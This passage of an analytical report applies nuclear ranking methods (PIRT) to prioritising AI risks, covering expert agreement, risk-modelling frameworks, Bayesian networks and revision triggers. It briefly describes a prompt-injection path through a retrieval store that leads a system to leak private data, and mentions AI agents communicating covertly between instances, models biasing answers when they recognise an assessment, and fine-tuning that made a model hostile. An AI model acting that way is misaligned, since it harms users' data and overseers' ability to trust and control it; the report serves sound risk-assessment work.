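Lambros and Wilson combined the two rankings, giving the vote a weight of three quarters and the incidents one quarter. Three risks, including vector-store weaknesses, were ranked by the vote alone because recall could not be estimated from the incident data. The low weight for incidents is sensible because the databases are patchy, the classification contains errors, and the list is supposed to express what practitioners think. Lambros and Wilson also mention that the incidents agree only weakly with the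 experts, but this is a poor reason to give the incidents less weight, because evidence that counts for less whenever it contradicts the experts cannot do much to correct them.

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because four language models, three of which had also labelled the incidents, did not improve on the incident ranking when used as classifiers. But this tests how the incident ranking depends on the classifier and has little bearing on whether the experts are right. They acknowledge a weakness in the answer key, which is that one of them labelled all 1,200 incidents alone. His final decision overruled the models' consensus on 553.

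Lambros and Wilson report the combined result in tiers, which is a good model for an AI panel. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure share the top tier, with a 99% and a 95% probability of being in the first three. Three more risks form the middle tier, and the other five form the bottom tier. They do not order the last four because the data cannot separate them. OWASP's official list, published in August 2026, numbers all ten. The tiers are closer to a PIRT's high, medium and low, and they imply no more precision than the evidence supports.

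### Priorities without a ranking

Experts can also set priorities by agreeing on an unordered list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a conference held in Singapore in April 2025. A committee of eight wrote a draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented on it over several rounds.

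The final document divides technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It does not rank the topics within them. O'Brien and colleagues note that this document and several other overviews of the field lack rankings, and give this as a reason for doing their survey.

Researchers can agree much more easily on a list of topics than on their order. Someone who thinks interpretability matters most can accept a document that also recommends better monitoring, but might not sign one that put monitoring first. The Singapore document is therefore good evidence that a wide range of researchers consider its topics worth studying. It is of almost no use for deciding which topic to fund if there is money for only one.

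An AI panel could still draw candidates for its list from the document, but it would first have to settle what counts as the system. Song and colleagues note that a separate filter that blocks questions about biological weapons falls into different areas of their scheme depending on whether it counts as part of the AI system. They also say that researchers use key terms differently, and they add a glossary that defines the terms as the document uses them.

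One of their priorities is precise, repeatable methods of measuring risk, which would directly help a PIRT. They want these methods partly to reduce the need for large safety margins. The NRC allowed realistic calculations of reactor accidents in 1988 for a similar reason.

### How much the fire experts disagreed

An AI panel's disagreements would be less worrying if reactor panels disagreed in the same ways. The fire panel is a useful comparison because it did not have to reach a consensus. Its seven members met three times, for three days each. Each member scored the importance of a phenomenon and explained the score. A facilitator then sought agreement and recorded the reasons for any disagreement that remained. When the votes stayed split, the summary used the majority's score. The panel scored knowledge of each phenomenon as a group and recorded dissent in notes.

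Panelists argued at length about what counted as a phenomenon and what was only a parameter of one. They also disagreed about some scores. For the control-room fire, only half the panel gave high importance to how people in the room would notice the fire.

The panel's most instructive disagreement was about smoke detectors. According to Olivier and Nowlen, the panel had no real dispute about the importance of detecting a fire, because detection sets off everything that follows, but it was "sharply divided" about the state of knowledge. Some panelists thought the formulas in standard handbooks were adequate, while others thought they did not reflect how detectors work and could not be trusted for many kinds of fire.

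A low knowledge score would put smoke detectors in the top level for research, while a high score would put them in the bottom level with the unimportant phenomena.

Discussion narrowed the dispute considerably. Everyone agreed that the formulas worked for a substantial fire under a flat, unobstructed ceiling, but they disagreed about more complicated spaces, such as a control room with a grated false ceiling below the concrete one. The final list of research priorities includes the performance of detectors in complex spaces, which is a much more useful entry than "smoke detectors" would have been. Respondents to the survey of AI research areas gave their scores separately, without such a discussion.

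### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how closely several people's rankings agree. It is 1 if they all give the same ranking and 0 if every item gets the same average rank. In an invented example, three fire experts rank four phenomena from 1 (most important) to 4 (least important).

| Phenomenon | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat released by the fire | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
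| Smoke spread | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Detector response | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Heating of the walls | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the experts had no shared view, the sums would tend to be similar. If they agreed perfectly, the sums would be as far apart as possible. Let S be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean, which is 7.5:

S = 3.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 4.5² = 35

With m experts and n phenomena, the largest possible value of S is m²(n³ − n)/12, so

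W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) ≈ 0.78

This is fairly strong agreement, but a panel should compare its W with the average for random rankings, which is 1/m (0.33 for three experts) rather than zero.

Kendall's W requires everyone to rank the same items, so a simple W can't be calculated for the 53-expert survey. A PIRT panel could calculate it from the panelists' individual scores, with a correction for the many ties that result from scoring items "high", "medium" or "low".

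Experts who hold the same beliefs can still produce a low W. Suppose four experts all think the right order of four phenomena is A, B, C, D in one scenario and D, C, B, A in another. If the panel names the scenario, W is 1 for either one. If it doesn't, and two experts imagine each scenario, every phenomenon's ranks add up to 10, so S and W are both zero.

The fire panel's scores changed with the scenario. When panelists thought sprinklers could control a fire, they generally rated phenomena related to sprinklers as highly important. They rated these phenomena low for a high-pressure spray of burning oil, which they thought sprinklers could not control. Experts asked without a scenario how important sprinklers are at nuclear plants might have seemed to disagree badly.

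A high W can also mislead, because experts may agree on something false or all overlook the same phenomenon, as they apparently did with emergent misalignment.

### Whether the experts are the problem

These results suggest that AI rankings may be unstable mainly because experts judge any complicated system inconsistently, rather than because of anything specific to neural networks. The fire panel's disputes and the differences between PIRTs of similar reactors support this explanation.

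O'Brien and colleagues' survey provides a rough test of whether neural networks are the main cause of disagreement, and its results suggest they are not. The survey covers computer hardware and buildings as well as neural networks, and four of the ten areas with the greatest disagreement concern physical security: data centres, tamper-proof enclosures, monitoring built into hardware, and chips that compute on encrypted data. The five areas with the greatest agreement all concern testing, monitoring or securing AI models and agents.

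Experts disagreed much more about some topics than others. The variance of their importance scores (the average squared distance from the mean) was 0.38 for detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities and 2.14 for data-centre security. Scores picked at random from 1 to 5 would have an expected variance of 2. These results suggest that experts can disagree about data-centre security at least as much as about neural networks.

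The test is weak, though. Seven people rated each hardware area, probably the same seven, so one or two unusual respondents could have produced most of the disagreement. The areas also describe research programmes, and experts can agree that it is worth testing models for hidden capabilities but still disagree completely about which capabilities a particular model has.

Two of the largest disagreements among experts concern neural networks. Their ratings of research on designing provably safe AI systems had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, and their ratings of research on tracing the features and circuits inside a model had a variance of 2.95 for importance. The value of either kind of research depends on whether its methods will work on large models, and nobody has a theory that could settle that question.

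The expert rankings are poor evidence that phenomena in neural networks are especially hard to rank. Small samples, undefined scenarios and overlapping categories could have caused most of the rankings' instability, and would cause the same problems in a survey about reactors.

Neural network results also varied in studies that did not ask any experts, so expert judgement cannot explain that instability. GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, and the random seed could determine whether a small transformer learned to add longer numbers. Even a panel of perfectly consistent judges would have to decide which harness to use and which training run to rely on.

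To separate the two causes, a panel could score one model version in a fixed harness and scenario, then score the same version again six months later without seeing new evidence or its earlier answers. Any change would come from the experts. The panel could then score the developer's latest version in the same way. If the first two rankings had a correlation of 0.8 and the new version's ranking had a correlation of only 0.4 with either of them, most of the instability would come from the change of model. If all the correlations were about 0.4, the experts would be the main source of instability, and a more stable model would not help much.

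## Proposed adaptations

Attempts to adapt nuclear methods to AI have mostly started from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a disaster is, rather than from the PIRT. Three detailed proposals appeared in 2025 and early 2026, but they produce risk levels, sums of money or probabilities instead of a table of phenomena scored for importance and knowledge. A PIRT panel could still borrow a good deal from them because it would face the same difficulties.

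### Searching by aspect instead of listing failures

Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, so Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors four categories in which to look for hazards. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects like biology or software flaws. Affordances are the inputs and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are what is harmed, such as public institutions or people's bodies. Each category is divided into finer levels, down to individual hazards, for which the framework provides only examples and assessors add their own.

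Assessors consider one aspect of the system at a time. They hold the others fixed, imagine that aspect at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm both from what the system does well, such as helping an attacker, and from what it does badly, such as noticing the side effects of a plan. A system that is good at carrying out plans and bad at noticing side effects may be more harmful than one with only one of these traits.

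More thorough versions of the assessment add a matrix for checking pairs of aspects. With 40 aspects, checking all 780 pairs is feasible, but there are 9,880 groups of three. For larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from catalogues of known and imagined threats.

This search probably would not have found emergent misalignment before 2025. Access to fine-tuning would probably count as an affordance and knowledge of software flaws as domain knowledge, so an assessor could have reached the cell where the two meet. But the obvious entry for that cell is "the model writes insecure code". The assessor would have had to guess the result of Betley's experiment to write "the model becomes hostile to humans". The matrix can show that nobody has examined a combination, but people still have to think of the hazard.

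Next, assessors trace a path from the aspect to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker adds a document containing hidden instructions to the store that a question-answering system searches. The system later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, and the instructions make it send private data to an outsider. Assessors can trace the path forward from the capability or backward from the harm. Working backward helps them notice paths they missed.

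They then choose a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The likelihood levels range from odds of 1 in 10 or better to odds worse than 1 in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

To estimate the likelihood, assessors can multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the capability exists, a 20% chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and a 2% chance that the misuse succeeds in causing the harm:

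0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.002

The three guesses give an estimate of 1 in 500. If the band runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, any one of the guesses could be half the true value without changing the band, so bands suit rough estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also warns that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped. It points to the UK's National Risk Register, which uses bands to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks.

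The way the framework combines scores is less suitable for ranking. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, but the final score is the highest one that remains. The summary for a group of aspects also uses the highest risk level among its scenarios. Using the highest value guards against underestimation, which is reasonable when deciding whether to release a model. But if five assessors' estimates scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of one band, the highest will be about 1.2 bands too high on average. A risk on which everyone agrees isn't inflated this way, so a disputed risk can rank above a larger one that is well understood. In a PIRT, the dispute would usually lower the knowledge score and leave the importance score unchanged.

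Experts in risk assessment reviewed the framework, and Wisakanto and colleagues revised it in response. In 2025 their workbook was an alpha version in initial user testing, and they left studies of its coverage and consistency for later. A useful test would give two teams the same AI system and compare the hazards they identify and the risk levels they assign.

### A two-step example with probabilities

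Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead models a few scenarios in enough detail to put numbers on each step.

They start with combinations of attacker, target and method of attack. For hacking, their categories gave 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set using past incidents and plausibility. They concede that this favours familiar attacks.

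The risk model for each scenario has four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is further divided into steps. All the numbers are first estimated for attackers with little or no AI, and experts then estimate how AI would change them.

Suppose criminals have to get into a company's network and then run ransomware, which locks the company's files until it pays. For each step, an expert gives a central estimate and a range, and the analyst fits a Beta distribution to them. A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, set by two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and larger a and b make it narrower.

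| Step | Central estimate | 90% range | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 30% | 15–48% | Beta(6, 14) |
| Running the ransomware | 50% | 30–70% | Beta(8, 8) |

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each distribution, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 22% × 45% ≈ 10% and the next 35% × 58% ≈ 20%. The products average 15%, and 90% of them lie between about 6% and 27%. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges would give 4.5% to 34%, which is too wide because the two values are rarely both at the low end or both at the high end.

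If criminals make 200 attempts a year and each success costs $100,000, the expected damage is

200 × 0.15 × $100,000 = $3 million

with a 90% range of about $1.2 million to $5.3 million. The example fixes the number of attempts and the damage, but Murray and colleagues treat these as uncertain too. For quantities that can exceed 1, they use the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched over a wider range.

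Now the experts imagine criminals with an AI model that can reliably solve every task in a hacking benchmark up to a certain difficulty. Suppose they raise the two probabilities to 45% and 60% and double the number of attempts. Expected damage becomes

400 × 0.45 × 0.60 × $100,000 = $10.8 million

or 3.6 times as much. More attempts account for a factor of 2 and better odds for a factor of 1.8, which suggests that a defence against sheer volume would be worth at least as much as one that makes each attack harder.

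To keep up with rapid releases, Murray and colleagues repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty and interpolate between the answers. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, but when a new AI model comes out, the analyst can look up its benchmark result on the existing curve. This works only while the benchmark still distinguishes between models. Problems with testing also affect it, since a model that scores differently in two harnesses has two places on the curve.

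The example also gives a ranking of the steps. When uncertainties are fairly small, each step's contribution to the variance of a product is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean. This is (0.10/0.30)² ≈ 0.11 for getting in and (0.12/0.50)² ≈ 0.06 for running the ransomware. The first step accounts for about two thirds of the variance, so a researcher who wants a better forecast should study it first. Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, which closely resembles the quantitative PIRT, for deciding what to test next.

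### Errors that affect every step

The calculation treats errors in estimating the two steps as independent. A weak harness breaks this assumption because it makes an AI model look worse at both steps. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the combined probability rises from about 6 percentage points to nearly 9.

Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the estimates in each draw from the same expert, so an expert who is optimistic about the first step can be optimistic about the second too. This does not correct mistakes that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if they included the chance that tests had missed some of a model's ability, that chance would outweigh every other parameter. Given how much Astra's score depended on its harness, it seems too large to leave out.

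They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the method probably underestimates risks dominated by a few enormous losses. They suggest modelling those risks separately.

The method has been tested more than the aspect-based search, but only its use for hacking has been tested in depth. In one check, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert the 12 probabilities and their rationales after falsifying three of each, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, and someone who catches planted errors may still make the same mistakes as the analysts.

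Comparing forecasts with events would be a better test. In one of their risk models, Murray and colleagues predict that skilled criminal groups will each carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI models master BountyBench, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice, but admit that it will be hard to attribute to one level of AI capability, because models and attacks are changing at the same time. They also want to register predictions before trials that compare people with and without AI help.

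In the laboratory trial with novices, a risk model that used the researchers' expected success rates would have been wrong by a factor of about three for the group without language models and nearly eight for the group with them.

### Simulated experts

Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biology or hacking to make these estimates, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model as a panel. They gave it five invented profiles of cybersecurity experts, including one who attacks companies' systems to test them, and averaged its answers.

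The simulated panel gave sensible results in several checks. Its estimates rose when the hypothetical AI could solve harder tasks and changed in the right direction when the attackers or defences improved. When the analysts based the same estimate on two similar benchmarks, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The panel's trends and reasons were close to those of one of two groups of human experts, but this is only modest support because the two groups evidently disagreed with each other.

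In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that using language models to estimate the risks of AI is circular. A blind spot common to language models could affect both the system and its assessment. More capable models might recognise that they are taking part in an assessment and give biased answers. Ordinary training can also cause bias. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which language models' estimates favoured subjects well represented in their training data and differed between models.

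Circularity alone does not make the estimates wrong. Human experts also assess work by people with the same education, and a language model can be right about the weaknesses of language models. But users need some outside check, and for catastrophic risks there are hardly any outcomes to check against. Evidence from related tasks is discouraging. When Chen, Lee and colleagues asked leading models to predict which training data would cause misbehaviour, they did about as well as chance.

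Five profiles are also not five independent experts. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, Kohli's formula would make them worth

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent experts. A small spread between their answers would therefore say little about how far the average is from the truth.

Simulated experts are probably best used to repeat a calculation many times or to find rows that a human panel should review again. They can rescore hundreds of rows after a change in assumptions, which no human panel would want to do. A panel could check a sample of the results against its own judgement before relying on the rest, but it would be unwise to let simulated experts lower the priority of a dangerous capability without such a check.

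### Bayesian networks

AI companies' policies set thresholds at which a model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds are vague. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of various skill levels. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing thresholds on Bayesian networks, which can combine test results, expert opinion and reports of attacks.

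A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When new evidence arrives, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the related events.

This suits the problem of unreliable tests. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model can carry out some attack. Testers try to make it do so, and it fails. If their harness would bring out the ability only half the time, the updated probability is

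0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If the harness would bring it out 90% of the time, the result would be about 0.02. The panel can therefore state how much a failed test should count and argue openly about the assumption.

A second failure in an unrelated harness of the first kind would lower the probability from 11% to about 6%. A second failure in the same harness might hardly lower it, because whatever hid the ability the first time would probably hide it again. The analyst can represent this by giving the two results a common cause. The calculation still depends on how often the harness would reveal an ability that exists, which testers can usually only guess.

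A network can also include interactions that a PIRT leaves out. If an event has two possible causes, the analyst might enter a probability of 1% with neither, 2% with either one alone and 40% with both. The analyst at least has to enter a number for the two causes together.

An event with n yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so three causes need 8 and ten need 1,024. If each cause has three possible states, ten causes have 59,049 combinations. Experts cannot make that many careful judgements, and there is little past data to use instead. Analysts can simplify by assuming that some causes act independently, but they may then lose the interactions that made the network useful.

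The other main limitation is that a standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback directly, because it can't contain a loop. Better phishing emails, for example, lead companies to install better filters, which lead criminals to change their emails. An analyst can represent this by adding a copy of each event for every month, but then has to estimate many more probabilities. The workshop paper acknowledges both limitations, along with the difficulty of getting reliable estimates from experts.

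In their white paper's case study on phishing, Jackson and colleagues turn general claims about AI-written messages and automated attacks into measurable variables. They intend the case study as an illustration and do not propose a definitive threshold. It shows how someone could build a network of such variables, but testing the network would require comparing its predictions with later attacks.

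### Keeping an assessment current

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define those methods. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues try to identify what such methods still lack. All three proposals' lead authors helped write the paper. They are frank about their methods' weaknesses, but the paper is not an independent review. Several of its recommendations would work in a PIRT, which needs no probabilities.

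One proposed adaptation is to keep a register of assumptions. For each number in a risk model, the analyst records the assumptions behind it, the evidence for them and how confident the experts are. A PIRT already has written reasons beside its scores, but a register makes it easy to find every score that depends on a given assumption.

Suppose five rows in a table depend on the assumption that instances of an AI model cannot exchange messages. When OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026, they could have used a register of assumptions to find those rows weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This would have worked only if someone had written the assumption down. People tend not to record what seems obvious, and isolation between test instances may have seemed obvious.

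Someone also has to watch for evidence that an assumption has failed. The workshop participants suggested monitoring incident databases, reports from security firms and records of how people use AI services. Companies hold the usage records, so an outside panel would need an agreement to see them.

The participants did not agree on how often to revise a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence, and not only a fixed schedule, should prompt revisions. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or a failed assumption could each prompt one. An annual review might miss several important releases one year and waste effort the next.

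A trigger for rescoring works best as a number agreed in advance, like the NRC's 50°F rule for changes in the calculated peak temperature. An AI panel could rescore its capability rows whenever a model is at least 5 points above the last one scored on Epoch AI's index. Starting from Claude Opus 4, this rule would have required new scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.1, 4.7 or 4.8. The rule compares each release with the last model scored, rather than the previous release, because a series of small increases could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering a rescore.

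This would save much of the work of a full review at every release, but a general index is a poor trigger for reviewing rows about behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile, and its programming ability hardly needed to change for that to happen. A row about hostile behaviour would need a different trigger, such as any further training, even if the developer considers the change minor.

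The 50°F rule uses the same quantity as the safety limit, so engineers can see how much of the margin a change has used up. This scheme is weaker here because a five-point change on a capability index has no fixed relation to harm. A panel would have to choose the trigger by judgement and adjust it if scores changed sharply without reaching it.

### Whether the order survives

The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models of the same danger, built on different assumptions. Weather forecasters and climate scientists already combine models in this way. If the results agree, confidence in them should increase, and if they differ, the difference helps identify which assumptions matter most.

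For setting priorities, the order may be enough. Suppose two teams estimate the annual damage that each of three defences would prevent:

| Defence | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the use of an AI service | $40 million | $400 million |
| Restricting access to hacking tools | $10 million | $90 million |
| Training office staff to spot fake emails | $2 million | $30 million |

The teams' estimates differ by a factor of 9 to 15, but both teams would fund monitoring first. Their figures are not reliable enough to determine whether total damage will exceed $100 million. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the required quality of a risk model depends on its purpose. They suggest conservative or upper-bound estimates for safety thresholds, but rough estimates can be adequate for choosing between defences. This supports using the PIRT, because its purpose is to set priorities.

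A panel can also test a ranking within one risk model by varying the inputs. Suppose the estimate for one row is three times that for another, and each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the errors are independent, the first row still ranks higher in about 76% of simulated cases. If its estimate is ten times as large, it ranks higher in about 93%. A panel might reasonably put the first pair in the same tier and rank the second pair in order.

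A ranking can be more reliable than the numbers behind it, because an error that multiplies both rows by the same amount does not change their order. But testing errors do not always affect rows equally. Changing the harness greatly altered the effect of reasoning effort on Astra's score, so it could change the order of rows as well as their values.

The workshop paper recommends checking whether the relative importance of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. It describes such stability as a sign of internal coherence, not proof that the risk model is right. Two teams that read the same papers and use similar AI models as simulated experts could easily agree on a wrong ranking of the inputs.

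### An illustrative row

A PIRT panel could combine several of these ideas by adding a few fields to its table. The following row illustrates this with invented results. It uses the earlier rule that an outcome of more than 25 companies out of 100 counts as high importance and an outcome of 5 to 25 counts as medium.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The AI model breaks into a small company's network without human help |
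| Scenario | Criminals use separate instances to attack 100 companies with ordinary defences |
| Figure of merit | Number of companies whose files the criminals reach |
| Model version | Model A, weights dated 3 August 2026, with no further training |
| Test protocol | Two harnesses; 50 million tokens per attempt; ten attempts per task; cheating counts as failure, with results under the opposite rule also reported |
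| Importance | High: 55 companies with the better harness, 12 with the other |
| Knowledge level | Low |
| Reasons | Results vary widely between harnesses, and success is still increasing at the token limit |
| Main assumption | The instances do not share what they learn |
| Evidence date | 1 September 2026 |
| Revision triggers | New weights or further training; a harness that changes the result by at least 10 companies; publication of the weights; evidence against the main assumption; otherwise, six months |

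The test protocol lets another team repeat the measurement, and readers can see from the two results that they shouldn't treat 55 as a fixed property of the model. The version and date keep anyone from unknowingly applying the score to next year's model. If instances begin to cooperate, readers can tell from the main assumption that this row needs revisiting.

None of the additional fields gives an upper limit. This matters little here because the row already has the highest importance score, which a better harness would not change. It would matter much more for a row that scored low after every harness tried had failed, because that score could be badly wrong even if the date and protocol were accurate.

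The triggers also create work. Suppose a panel has 60 rows, a new leading model triggers half of them, and each triggered row takes a team two working days to test and rescore. That is 60 working days, but the lead on Epoch AI's index has typically changed every seven weeks, or 35 working days, so one team would fall behind. The panel could hire a second team or rescore only the most important rows, but if it always skipped the rows with low scores, it would miss any whose scores should have risen.

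Some changes would not set off any trigger. If criminals obtained a copy of the weights and trained it further in private, the panel would not know that the version in its table was no longer the one in use. The triggers also apply only to existing rows, so they could not have alerted a panel to emergent misalignment before anyone had listed it.
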